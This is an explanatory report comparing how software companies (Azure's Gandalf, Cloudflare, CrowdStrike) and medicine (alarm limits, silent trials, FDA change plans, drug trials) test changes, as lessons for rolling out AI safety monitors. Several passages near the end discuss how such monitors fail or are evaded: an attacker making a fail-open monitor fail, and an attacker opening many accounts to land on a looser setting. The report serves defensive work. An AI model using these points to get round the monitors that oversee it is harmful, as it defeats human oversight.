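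### Gandalf, an automatic check at Microsoft

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, uses a system called Gandalf to decide whether each rollout should continue. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system worked in 2018, when Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day. Nearly half of Azure's clusters (groups of machines) received several updates in one day, so the main difficulty was working out which update had caused a fault.

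Gandalf first forecasts how often each type of fault should occur, using the past 30 days. It treats a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast as abnormal. Each fault then counts against any update that the machine received shortly beforehand, and in favour of any update that it received shortly afterwards, since that update can't have been the cause. Gandalf also calculates

location score = affected machines that had received the update / all affected machines

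and drops an update from suspicion if the score is below 0.8. Suppose 50 machines have a new fault, and 45 of them had received update A but only 20 had received update B. The scores are 0.9 and 0.4, so only A remains a suspect. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases judges whether the damage is serious enough to stop the rollout.

The location score serves much the same purpose as a comparison group. Adding it raised Gandalf's precision by 77%, while removing evidence from faults that occurred before an update lowered precision by only 8.7%.

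Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines. Its precision was 92.4%, and no bad rollout of these updates caused a high-impact outage. Li and colleagues call this 100% recall, but by the rule of three, the true miss rate could still have been about 2%. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspect rollouts before they reached the main production regions.

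For another group of services, Gandalf raised 39 alerts over more than 1,200 regional rollouts. Two were false alarms, and it missed two real problems. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, but by these counts Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real problems, or about 95%. The 99.8% matches the share of approved rollouts that were sound, which is high mainly because most rollouts are sound.

The system made its first decision in about five minutes and a more thorough one in about three hours. Rollouts to all of Azure took less than half as long as before because staff no longer had to settle each doubtful alert by email.

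A correct warning may not stop a bad update if people overrule it. In one case, Gandalf issued a warning to stop an update in the canary regions, but the responsible team dismissed the errors as unrelated, based on past experience. The release manager let the rollout continue. Gandalf issued another warning at the next stage, and the team investigated and found that the update was at fault.

### The dry run that stopped a network

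Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests to customers' websites and blocks those that look like attacks. In 2019 the company tested new firewall rules in "simulate" mode, its form of shadow mode. On 2 July, an engineer released a rule in this mode to every data centre at once. Within minutes the rule had used up the processing capacity that handled web traffic, and Cloudflare's traffic had fallen by about 80%.

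The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. The part that caused the trouble amounted to "any text, then any text, then an equals sign, then any text". The software tries one way of dividing the input among these parts and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps. With 20 x's after the equals sign, it takes 555. The number of steps grows much faster than the length of the input, so checking long requests kept the processors busy even though Cloudflare ignored the rule's results.

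Cloudflare had tested the rule against a large collection of recorded and artificial requests, and the rule gave the right verdicts. The tests didn't measure processor use, and timing them wouldn't have helped because the new rule didn't make them noticeably slower. Replay would have caught the fault only with inputs chosen to make the rule use a lot of processor time. The fault appeared when the rule ran in shadow mode, and it caused the outage. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) lists running simulated rules on the same machines as enforced ones among the contributing factors. Copying the traffic to separate machines would have exposed the fault without harming anyone, and a staged rollout would probably have confined its effects to employees.

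Cloudflare released its software in stages but exempted firewall rules so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. The exemption applied to every rule change, an average of one every three hours, including this one, which wasn't urgent.

A few weeks earlier, the company's engineers had also accidentally removed a cap on processor use that might have limited the damage. They were rewriting the firewall to use less processor time. Any team that runs a candidate beside a live monitor, including in the log-only modes of AI gateways, needs a similar cap. If the candidate takes too long, the software should abandon the candidate's verdict and let the request continue.

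Rolling back was also slow because the written plan required building the whole firewall twice and the outage had cut engineers off from some of their tools. They eventually used a switch that turned the firewall off worldwide, and traffic recovered 27 minutes after the release. Cloudflare restored the processor limit, checked all 3,868 managed rules for similar patterns and planned to release rules in stages, with an emergency route for active attacks.

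### A detection update that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells software, called a sensor, that watches computers for signs of an attack. The company released the sensor's code in stages, starting internally, but didn't do the same for updates to what the sensor looked for (CrowdStrike, 2024). On 19 July 2024, one of those updates crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024).

The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that use Windows' channels for communication between programs. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect for months because every update had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The July update set a specific condition there.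 When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed the computer.

Several checks could have found the mismatch but did not. The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator, a program that checks updates before release, compared the new file with the definition, so it expected 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) notes that earlier updates had worked on customers' machines, but none had used the faulty field, so their success did not show that the field worked.

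Replay would have caught this fault if CrowdStrike had loaded the actual update into a real sensor and fed it ordinary activity. The validator checked the file without running it. Shadow mode would also have crashed customers' computers, because the failure came before the sensor produced any verdict. A staged rollout would have limited the crashes to the first group, though those computers would still have needed repair. A rollback can't fix a computer that crashes before it can download the old file. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

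CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. New tests use a specific condition in every field, and the company now tests every update, not only the first one of each type. Updates that pass a canary test go to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. Customers can also choose when and where to accept updates. Waiting protects them from faulty updates but leaves them exposed to new attacks for longer.

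### Two global changes in three weeks

Cloudflare's bot detector is an adaptive monitor that scores how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. Its model uses a list of request traits, called features. Software rebuilt this list every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. This process failed on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers began changing the access permissions in a database. The new permissions made a second copy of the entries visible, and the query that built the feature list returned both copies because it didn't specify which part of the database to read. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for 200. The duplicates pushed the list past 200, and the program that handles Cloudflare's traffic stopped with an error.

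The engineers were making the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time. This didn't protect customers, because any bad list that resulted still reached the whole network within seconds. The gradual change also made the fault harder to find. Each new list was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, after they had stopped the updates and restored an old list.

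Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which showed no visible errors but wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would therefore have blocked many real visitors. A health check that counted only errors would have passed the bad list on those machines.

A replay test that loaded each new list on one test machine and scored a few recorded requests would have caught both failures. Shadow mode would have been no safer than a normal release if it had loaded the list into the live program. Sending each list to a small group first would have limited the damage, as long as someone also checked the scores.

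On 5 December, Cloudflare was responding to a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It was raising the amount of each request that its firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, and releasing the change in stages (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules didn't support the larger size. They weren't using the tool, so they switched it off through a system that updates every server within seconds.

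An instruction in the live rule set ran the test rules. The switch made the firewall skip that instruction, but later code still tried to read its results and failed because there were none. The error had gone unnoticed for years because no one had ever used the switch on that kind of instruction. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

Replaying almost any request with the test tool switched off would have revealed the fault, but Cloudflare's engineers had no obvious reason to check what would happen when they turned the tool off. Shadow mode couldn't have helped, because it was what they were turning off. A staged rollout would have caught the fault only if the first group included customers who were on the older traffic software and also used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules, since only those customers were affected.

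### Cloudflare's programme for gradual settings

After the second outage, Cloudflare prioritized releasing settings in the same stages as code, making each system fail more safely, and giving engineers emergency access to their own tools. It planned to finish by the end of March 2026.

One change made under the programme also caused an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to automate a risky manual task, removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. The new job was supposed to fetch addresses awaiting deletion, but its request was missing a value, so the system returned every customer-owned address block and the job began deleting them.

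The job worked through the blocks one at a time and withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At the same pace, it would have deleted every block in a little over three hours. Gradual release limited the damage, but this was not a full staged rollout because nothing checked the results between steps.

The engineers had tested the steps a customer would take but not a job that ran by itself, and their test data didn't expose the fault. A preview of the blocks to be deleted would have exposed it, because the list would have contained all of them. Undoing the change was also harder than switching back to an old setting, because for some customers the job had deleted other records too. Cloudflare restored the last of them about five hours after the first withdrawals.

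By May 2026, Cloudflare had completed the programme. A new system called Snapstone packages a change to settings, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and reverses it if something goes wrong. Teams can use Snapstone for anything from a data file to a single switch, including the kinds of change that caused both 2025 faults. Cloudflare still allows some instant changes.

The company has also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. One of these services was released more than 50 times in a week, each time to free customers first. This shows that staging can keep up with frequent changes, though it doesn't show how many faults staging catches.

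Cloudflare predicts that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, but the two faults that Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) reported in June don't test the prediction well. One was a hardware failure in Dallas, which no rollout process could have prevented. The other was an error in the security certificates of some websites, which returned two days after Cloudflare resolved it.

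### When an attack is under way

Security companies exempted their updates from staged release because, while a protective rule is being tested on a small group, everyone else remains exposed to the attacks it would block.

In October 2026, researchers were preparing to announce two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The fix was due at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but information leaked the day before. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the company's firewall first recorded a scanning tool named after the flaws at 03:59 that morning. Cloudflare (2026) had prepared a firewall rule before the announcement, and it was active for all customers by 03:02, less than an hour earlier.

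Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands within 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to *Cloudflare détecte des millions de tentatives d'exploitation après la divulgation d'une faille*. The total later reached millions. A rollout lasting a day would have left most customers without the rule throughout this increase.

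A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a new rule protects a million websites and has one chance in 1,000 of taking them all offline for 30 minutes. The expected loss from releasing it everywhere at once is

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 × 30 = 30,000 website-minutes

A ten-minute first stage would avoid nearly all of that loss. But if a break-in disrupts a website for a week, or about 10,000 minutes, the delay does more harm than good once it allows more than three extra break-ins. These numbers are invented, but they show why releasing immediately can be right during a large attack. A team can reduce the chance of a fault by using replay, and the number of break-ins by shortening the stage.

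The stage can be very short if the fault is severe. These are the times, in UTC, from Cloudflare's four outages:

| Date | Trouble begins | First alarm or report | Main recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2019 | 13:42 | 13:45 | 14:09 |
| 18 November 2025 | 11:28 | 11:31 | 14:30 |
| 5 December 2025 | 08:47 | 08:50 | 09:12 |
| 20 February 2026 | 17:56 | 18:13 | 23:03 |

In each of the three outages that spread almost instantly, the alarm came about three minutes after the trouble began. A five-minute first stage would probably have been long enough to catch the fault, provided that the first group had its own alarms. A total failure in 1% of traffic raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, which might not trigger an alarm set for the whole network. In February, when the damage spread gradually, nobody responded for 17 minutes.

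A safe fallback limits the damage from faults that get past this stage. Cloudflare's systems now keep using the last good settings if they can't read new ones. If no good settings are available, the systems either let traffic through unchecked or block it, depending on what the responsible team chose in advance. For a bot detector, letting traffic through is usually better than taking websites offline. A monitor that guards against instructions for biological weapons should probably block instead, because otherwise an attacker who learned how to make it fail could switch it off.

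Companies can also keep a separate, fast route for emergencies, but it is hard to stop ordinary changes from using it. Neither the firewall rule of July 2019 nor the switch of December 2025 was urgent, although the switch arose from urgent work. After the 2025 outages, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary". A company can limit use of the fast route by requiring users to name the attack that justifies it.

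Even a well-guarded emergency route may be used regularly. A month after the PHP flaws, Cloudflare (2026) released a rule for all customers against ruby2shell, a flaw in software for websites written in Ruby. Another PHP flaw followed the same month. The emergency route therefore needs its own quick tests, such as loading the rule on a few real machines and replaying recent traffic for several minutes.

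For that last flaw, Fastly's *Added virtual patch for CVE-2026-126714 (phpAfterShell), with protection against CVE-2026-115560* (2026) let some customers choose between logging suspicious requests and blocking them. Logging is a shadow run of the emergency rule, so the rule does not protect a customer who forgets to switch to blocking.

Urgent rules can be hard to judge from a log. The earlier PHP attacks contained no fixed piece of text for a rule to match. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and about a third of them were labelled as defensive checks. Blocking every request from these tools would have stopped some authorised security tests and missed any attacker who changed the tool's name.

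### Harm that the early stages miss

A small first group contains few rare events. By the rule of three, 10,000 exchanges without a failure are still compatible with 300 failures a day at the worked example's full traffic. Widening the release in several steps helps because each larger group can reveal rarer faults before the candidate reaches everyone.

Other faults appear only after the stage has ended. Li and colleagues describe an Azure update that caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours after it reached the machines, because a script had missed one version of the hardware. Gandalf's fast check covers only the hour before and the hour after an update, so the slower check, which covers 30 days, had to catch the fault. A delay can also cause a failure to be traced to the wrong update. In another case, an update deleted an important folder without causing any immediate problem. A later update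 failed because it needed the folder, and Gandalf identified that update as the cause.

Feedback on a fraud monitor arrives much later, since cardholders may take weeks to report a fraudulent payment. Waiting that long at every stage would make most changes impractical. A team can instead widen the rollout sooner and keep a small comparison group on the old setting to measure late effects.

A change can also do most of its harm to a group that the first stages leave out. One Azure update passed every early stage and failed only in the South France region, where it exposed an incompatibility in another component. Gandalf stopped the update after it had affected three customer subscriptions. When Cloudflare changed the order of some records in its answers to internet address lookups, only certain client programs could no longer read the answers. Average error rates hide failures like these.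 Starting with employees or free customers makes such failures more likely, because these users may not use the features that paying customers depend on. The first group should include at least a few users of every important type, and the team should check each type separately.

Staged releases also protect less well when many services share code. Uber analysed 500,000 changes to its code and found that 0.3% affected more than 1,000 services each. Many of Uber's services can detect a problem and roll back automatically, but not every service would detect every problem. If each service runs its own rollout, a faulty change can reach the first stage of hundreds of rollouts at once, so the combined first stage is large.

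For a safety monitor, the most important gap in ordinary health measures is that they don't count the dangerous events the monitor misses. The altitude warning setting at Guam would have passed every stage of a rollout, because it caused no software crashes and gave controllers fewer false alerts. Releasing a system to staff first, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, can reveal dangerous behaviour if it occurs, but a short period without incidents is weak evidence of safety. The team has to send known dangerous cases through each stage. In 2019, Cloudflare already had hundreds of artificial tests checking its firewall from outside, and one of them raised the first alarm on 2 July.

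## How does medicine test such changes, and how do the two practices compare?

Medicine also exposes people to changes step by step, but each step can take months or years, and an outside body has to approve many of them. Changing alarm limits, the medical change most like retuning an AI monitor, is an exception because a hospital unit can choose its own limits.

### Replaying oxygen alarms

In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (2016), Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested new alarm limits on stored readings from 962 intensive-care records at a Boston hospital. The records held 44,900 hours of oxygen readings, one per second, so software could work out when an alarm would have sounded at any limit and delay. Moving from a limit of 90% with a 15-second delay to 88% with a 25-second delay would have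 cut alarms by 62%.

They also counted how many of the dips that set off an alarm ended within a minute. Short dips often come from a patient moving, while long ones are more likely to need treatment. Their percentages give these figures for every 100 alarms at the old setting:

| Length of the dip | 90% limit, 15-second delay | 88% limit, 25-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a minute | 71 | 10 |
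| Longer than a minute | 29 | 28 |
| All alarms | 100 | 38 |

Almost all of the reduction came from short dips, as a hospital would hope. But the 28 long dips are not necessarily 28 of the original 29, because a long dip below 90% may contain two long dips below 88%, or none. Every remaining alarm would also sound at least ten seconds later than before.

The replay could not show how patients would have fared if nurses had not responded to the original alarms, and Lansdowne and colleagues did not know which dips mattered clinically. If some dips were short only because a nurse gave oxygen, the real reduction in alarms might be smaller than 62%, and patients might spend more time short of oxygen.

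The sample is also less varied than 44,900 hours suggests. A tenth of the records accounted for 57% of the overall alarm rate at the old setting, and for 82% at the loosest setting the team examined closely. The same patient could have many alarms in one three-hour period and none in the next. Lansdowne and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the limits to each patient and adjusting them during the stay. A single new default for the whole unit would mostly affect a few patients, and the top tenth in the replay contained only about 96 records.

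Hospitals can fill part of the gap by changing the limits on the ward and measuring the patients as well as the alarms. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes how a Mayo Clinic unit did this in steps in 2018 and 2019. At each step, staff recorded the alarm rate and the share of time that babies' oxygen stayed within its target range. The oxygen measurement includes the effect of nurses responding later or less often, which no replay can measure. But each step covered only 30 patient-days. By the rule of three, 30 patient-days without a serious event would still be compatible with a rate of one per ten patient-days.

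### Silent trials

A silent trial is medicine's version of shadow mode. Software makes predictions about current patients, but the staff treating them don't see the predictions.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial in Toronto that exposed a serious fault. The model being tested uses ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which kidneys will need surgery. The usual alternative is years of repeated scans, sometimes with painful tests. In the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

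From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients while the doctors treated them as usual. These are the results at each stage:

| Test | Kidneys | AUROC | Share of surgical cases flagged | Share of other kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial, after correcting the images | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
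| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. Anyone who looked only at missed cases would have thought it perfect.

Kwong and colleagues first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and more often had the problem on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the model's accuracy. The original test could not have revealed this, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

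The second silent trial was a fairer test than the corrected first one, because the team had used the first to find the fault. In the second trial, the model cleared only 54% of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. With 75 surgical cases among 711 kidneys, about four in five of the kidneys it flagged would not need surgery. Kwong and colleagues report that the model caught more than 90% of surgical cases in every subgroup, but only six of those cases were in girls. Catching all six is compatible with missing up to 39% of surgical cases in girls.

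Hiding the predictions also kept them from influencing the outcome data. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, and doctors decided who had surgery. If doctors can see the model's score, it may influence that decision and make the model seem more accurate than it is.

Silent trials elsewhere have found smaller losses. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on running models inside electronic medical records, reports that 12 models predicting laboratory results generally scored several percentage points lower on live patients than on stored records. One possible reason was that some data in the hospital's archive weren't yet available when the models made their live predictions. An AI monitor can also score lower live than in replay if its replay records include information that arrives only after the verdict.

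Silent trials in medicine vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 silent trials. Nearly all reported technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the predictions against what was wrong with the patients in that clinic, and some of those checks were more thorough than others. The studies also gave less attention to how staff would use the software. Tikhomirov and colleagues found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

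The length of the run varies too. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run covering 1,052 admissions at a London children's hospital. The team could compare results month by month, which a run of a few days would not allow.

A silent trial raises an ethical problem because it can withhold a correct warning. *Transforming sepsis management* discusses this problem for software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers normally justify withholding something from patients by saying that nobody yet knows whether it helps, but that argument weakens as the trial produces evidence in the model's favour. AI companies face the same problem. In the worked example, the candidate finds 30 dangerous exchanges a day that the incumbent allows, and reviewers may read about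 them while somebody could still prevent the harm. A team should decide before the run when reviewers may act on what they see.

After the silent stage, medicine also has a useful stage in which a person reviews the software's output before anything happens. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes this from letting the software act first and having people check afterwards. The reviewed stage shows how often staff accept or override the output and how much work it creates. Monitors that block chatbot replies in real time usually skip this stage because a person can't review each block before the user notices the delay. Reviewers have more time when a monitor pauses a long-running agent.

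### Changes approved in advance

A company that wants to change an authorised medical device may need to make a new submission to the FDA, which is slow for software that improves by retraining. The FDA therefore lets companies include a predetermined change control plan in the device's submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new submission each time. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

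The 2024 edition of the FDA guidance calls these parts the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. The protocol covers how the company will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows what the FDA expects. Its first worked example is patient monitoring software.

Suppose a company sells software that suppresses oxygen alarms caused by movement. An invented plan for it might look like this:

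- **Description of modifications.** The company may retrain the classifier on readings from new models of sensor.
- **Modification protocol.** Each new version must recognise at least 98% of 1,000 real low-oxygen events that the developers have never seen, and must suppress at least as many false alarms as the version in use.
- **Impact assessment.** The main benefit is fewer false alarms. The main risk is silence during a real event, so a simple alarm at a much lower limit always stays on.

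A change must satisfy both the description and the protocol. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a company can make such a change after recording it in its own quality system. Any other change falls under the FDA's ordinary rules and in most cases needs a new submission. Healthcare Dive adds that changes must stay within the device's intended use.

In the example, a version that recognises only 97% of the events falls outside the plan. So does one that recognises 99% if the company tested it on 500 events instead of 1,000. If the FDA had authorised the device only for adults, using it on newborns would fall outside the plan however well it performed. A company that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally.

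This arrangement resembles the criteria that Uber and Wu wrote down before looking at their results, except that an outside body holds a copy of the plan and can enforce it. It also resembles Lanotte's fixed limits on what a self-adjusting monitor may change. AI companies could adopt the same arrangement by agreeing on a plan with an outside evaluator.

A plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, but new attacks are often surprises. A plan for an AI monitor could instead set out an approved procedure, such as retraining on any newly reported attack and then repeating a fixed set of tests. The choice of tests would matter more than the approval. The tests should include known dangerous cases, and the protocol should limit the total loss in performance since the original version to prevent bio-creep.

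### Growing exposure in drug trials

A drug can't have a silent trial, because researchers can only learn what it does to people by giving it to them. Drug trials therefore resemble a staged rollout. Researchers begin with laboratory and animal tests, then give the drug to successively larger groups. The sizes below are typical but vary widely. The last column applies the rule of three to a trial in which no participant has a particular kind of harm.

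| Phase | People who receive the drug | Main purpose | Harm rate still possible after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Find a tolerable dose | 3% to 15% |
| 2 | 100 to 300 patients | See whether the drug seems to work | 1% to 3% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 3,000 patients | Compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| After approval | Everyone who is prescribed it | Look for rare and late harm | Falls as use grows |

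Stopping rules decide whether the next group gets the drug. A common rule in early cancer trials gives a dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a severe reaction. With two or more reactions, the researchers stop raising the dose. If each patient has a probability *p* of a severe reaction, the chance that the trial moves up is

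(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³

If *p* is the chance that a dose severely harms a patient, the rule lets the dose through 91% of the time when *p* is 10%, 49% when *p* is 30%, and 17% when *p* is 50%. The rule usually stops a very dangerous dose, but it lets through a dose that severely harms three patients in ten about half the time. It limits how many people are harmed at each step more reliably than it identifies a safe dose.

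Larger trials usually have a monitoring committee, independent of the company, that reviews the results at planned times. The committee can stop the trial for harm, for clear benefit, or because the drug is very unlikely to succeed. The statistical limits for stopping account for these repeated reviews. The researchers treating patients normally don't see the interim results, so they can't stop the trial when the results happen to look good or start treating the two groups differently. A company could similarly have people outside the development team read its shadow log.

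### TGN1412

A 2006 trial in London showed how badly the first step can go wrong. It tested TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulated T cells, a type of immune cell. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Animal tests had found no toxic effects.

On 13 March, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of the drug. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that six received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and two received a placebo. Within 90 minutes, all six had a violent inflammatory reaction, and within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with lung and kidney damage. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for eight days and the other for 16. Regulators tested the same batch and found no contamination and no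 error in how staff had made or given it, so the harm came from the drug itself.

*Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, explains that scientists later pointed to differences between humans and monkeys in CD28, the molecule on T cells to which TGN1412 binds, to explain why the drug affected them differently. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, notes that the monkeys had shown a hint of trouble by releasing low levels of cytokines, the signalling proteins that flooded the volunteers' blood. It also criticises TeGenero for doing too few tests on human cells and for calculating the first human dose as a fraction of the dose expected to cause no harm. That calculation assumed that the drug would be about as potent in humans as in monkeys. Simulated users can mislead in the same way if they react to a refusal differently from real ones.

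The short gaps between infusions made the harm much worse. Staff started the infusions ten minutes apart, so the last of the eight would have begun about 70 minutes after the first. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so most of the volunteers had received their doses before anyone could have shown a symptom. Waiting two hours after the first man received the drug would have spared the five others who received it.

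The British government appointed an expert group to investigate. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports the group's advice that similar trials should give the drug to one person first, then wait long enough for a reaction to develop before giving it to anyone else. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reports that the group's final report kept this advice and called for broader methods of choosing the dose and for outside experts to help assess riskier trials.

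In a rollout, too, a small group offers little protection if everyone in it receives the change before the first effects appear.

### RotaShield

RotaShield had the opposite problem, a harm too rare for the trials to identify. This vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children, went on sale in the United States after regulators licensed it on 31 August 1998. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in July 1999, gives the numbers for intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which part of the bowel folds into another.

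| Group in the trials before licensing | Infants | Cases | Cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the vaccine | 10,054 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Did not receive it | 4,633 | 1 | 2.2 |

The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccine, but six cases are too few to show a difference. The vaccinated group made up 68% of the infants, so a harmless vaccine would have had at least five of the six cases about 39% of the time:

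6 × 0.685⁵ × 0.315 + 0.685⁶ ≈ 0.39

The suspicion was still useful. The manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect, and an advisory committee asked for monitoring after licensing. By 7 July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition after an estimated 1.5 million doses.

Those reports did not look alarming as a total. Bowel blockages of this kind also happen to unvaccinated infants, at a rate of about 51 per 100,000 infants a year in New York. The number to expect by coincidence in the week after a dose was therefore

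1,500,000 × (1/52) × 51/100,000 ≈ 15

For doses given before June, the system had 11 reports of a blockage within a week, fewer than expected by chance. But the system relies on reports from doctors, parents and the manufacturer, so CDC warned that the true number could be much higher. Later estimates support this. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Each infant could have up to three doses, so 1.5 million doses would cover at least 500,000 infants and cause at least about 50 extra cases. The reporting system had received 15 reports in total, including any coincidental ones.

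CDC therefore looked at two places where investigators searched hospital records instead of waiting for reports. In a northern California health plan, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 among infants who never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, the corresponding rate after vaccination was 292. The numbers of doses imply that these rates came from only one case in California and three in Minnesota, and neither result was conclusive alone.

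CDC recommended postponing vaccination anyway, partly because the three sources agreed and partly because waiting would do little harm, since the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* reports that in October, after reviewing more data, the advisory committee concluded that the vaccine did raise the risk in the first week or two and withdrew its recommendation.

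Withdrawing the vaccine also left infants without its protection against rotavirus, which caused more than 50,000 hospital admissions and 20 to 40 deaths a year in the United States. In trials, the vaccine had prevented almost all such admissions. At the estimated risk, vaccinating all of the roughly four million infants born there each year would have caused about 400 extra bowel blockages. CDC noted that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus did more damage. According to *Rotavirus Vaccines*, new vaccines took another eight years to reach licensing. Returning a monitor to an earlier setting involves a similar choice, because it brings back the misses that the newer setting had prevented.

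Researchers tested each of the two successor vaccines on more than 60,000 infants. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* explains that trials of this size should have revealed a risk between one in 4,000 and one in 10,000, but they found none. If half the infants in a trial received the vaccine, a risk of one in 10,000 would mean only about three extra cases, so even 60,000 infants were barely enough. Some studies after licensing found an increased risk.

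### Software, medicine and AI monitors side by side

The table compares typical practice. Each column includes exceptions.

| | Software | Medicine | AI monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed first | Employees, then a small share of customers | Nobody in a silent trial; consenting volunteers in a drug trial | Nobody in shadow mode; then staff or a small share of users, who may not know |
| Who approves | The company, often through automatic checks | Regulators and ethics committees for drugs; the hospital for alarm limits | Usually the company, sometimes after outside testing |
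| How long a stage lasts | Minutes to days | Weeks for alarm limits, months for silent trials, months to years for drugs | Days to weeks |
| Whether harm is reversible | Usually, though lost data may not return | Often not | The setting is, but a dangerous answer or action may not be |
| Whether an adversary adapts | Mainly in security software | Rarely | Yes, for monitors that guard against misuse |
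| Who sees the results | The company, with public accounts of some large outages | Regulators, and often the public | The company, which publishes selected figures |

The comparison with software fails mainly because ordinary service-health metrics don't count missed attacks. Copying Cloudflare's rollout stages would protect an AI company from a monitor that breaks the service, but not from one that quietly stops catching dangerous requests.

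Small groups also give less protection against attackers than against accidents. If a looser setting applies to 1% of accounts, a random fault in it affects about 1% of users. But an attacker who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one with the looser setting, and can then send every request through that account. Assigning the setting to verified customers, or to whole organisations, makes this harder.

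Medicine is a better guide to testing for rare and irreversible harm than AI practice is, but a poor guide to how fast to test. The first Toronto silent trial lasted about five months, while Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards twice in about two months. A drug stays the same for decades, so the results of years of testing can remain useful, whereas a monitor setting may be obsolete before a trial that long ends. AI companies have an advantage because they can run two settings on the same million exchanges in a day, while a patient can't both take and not take a drug.

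Medical statistics also rely on the danger not responding to the test. A vaccine's risk to an infant's bowel doesn't change because a trial measured it, so a risk of one in 10,000 in a large trial is a reasonable forecast for similar infants elsewhere. But an attack that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts may succeed nearly every time after somebody publishes it. The Trio insulin system is a partial exception within medicine, because its users adapt to its faults, but they are trying to make it work.

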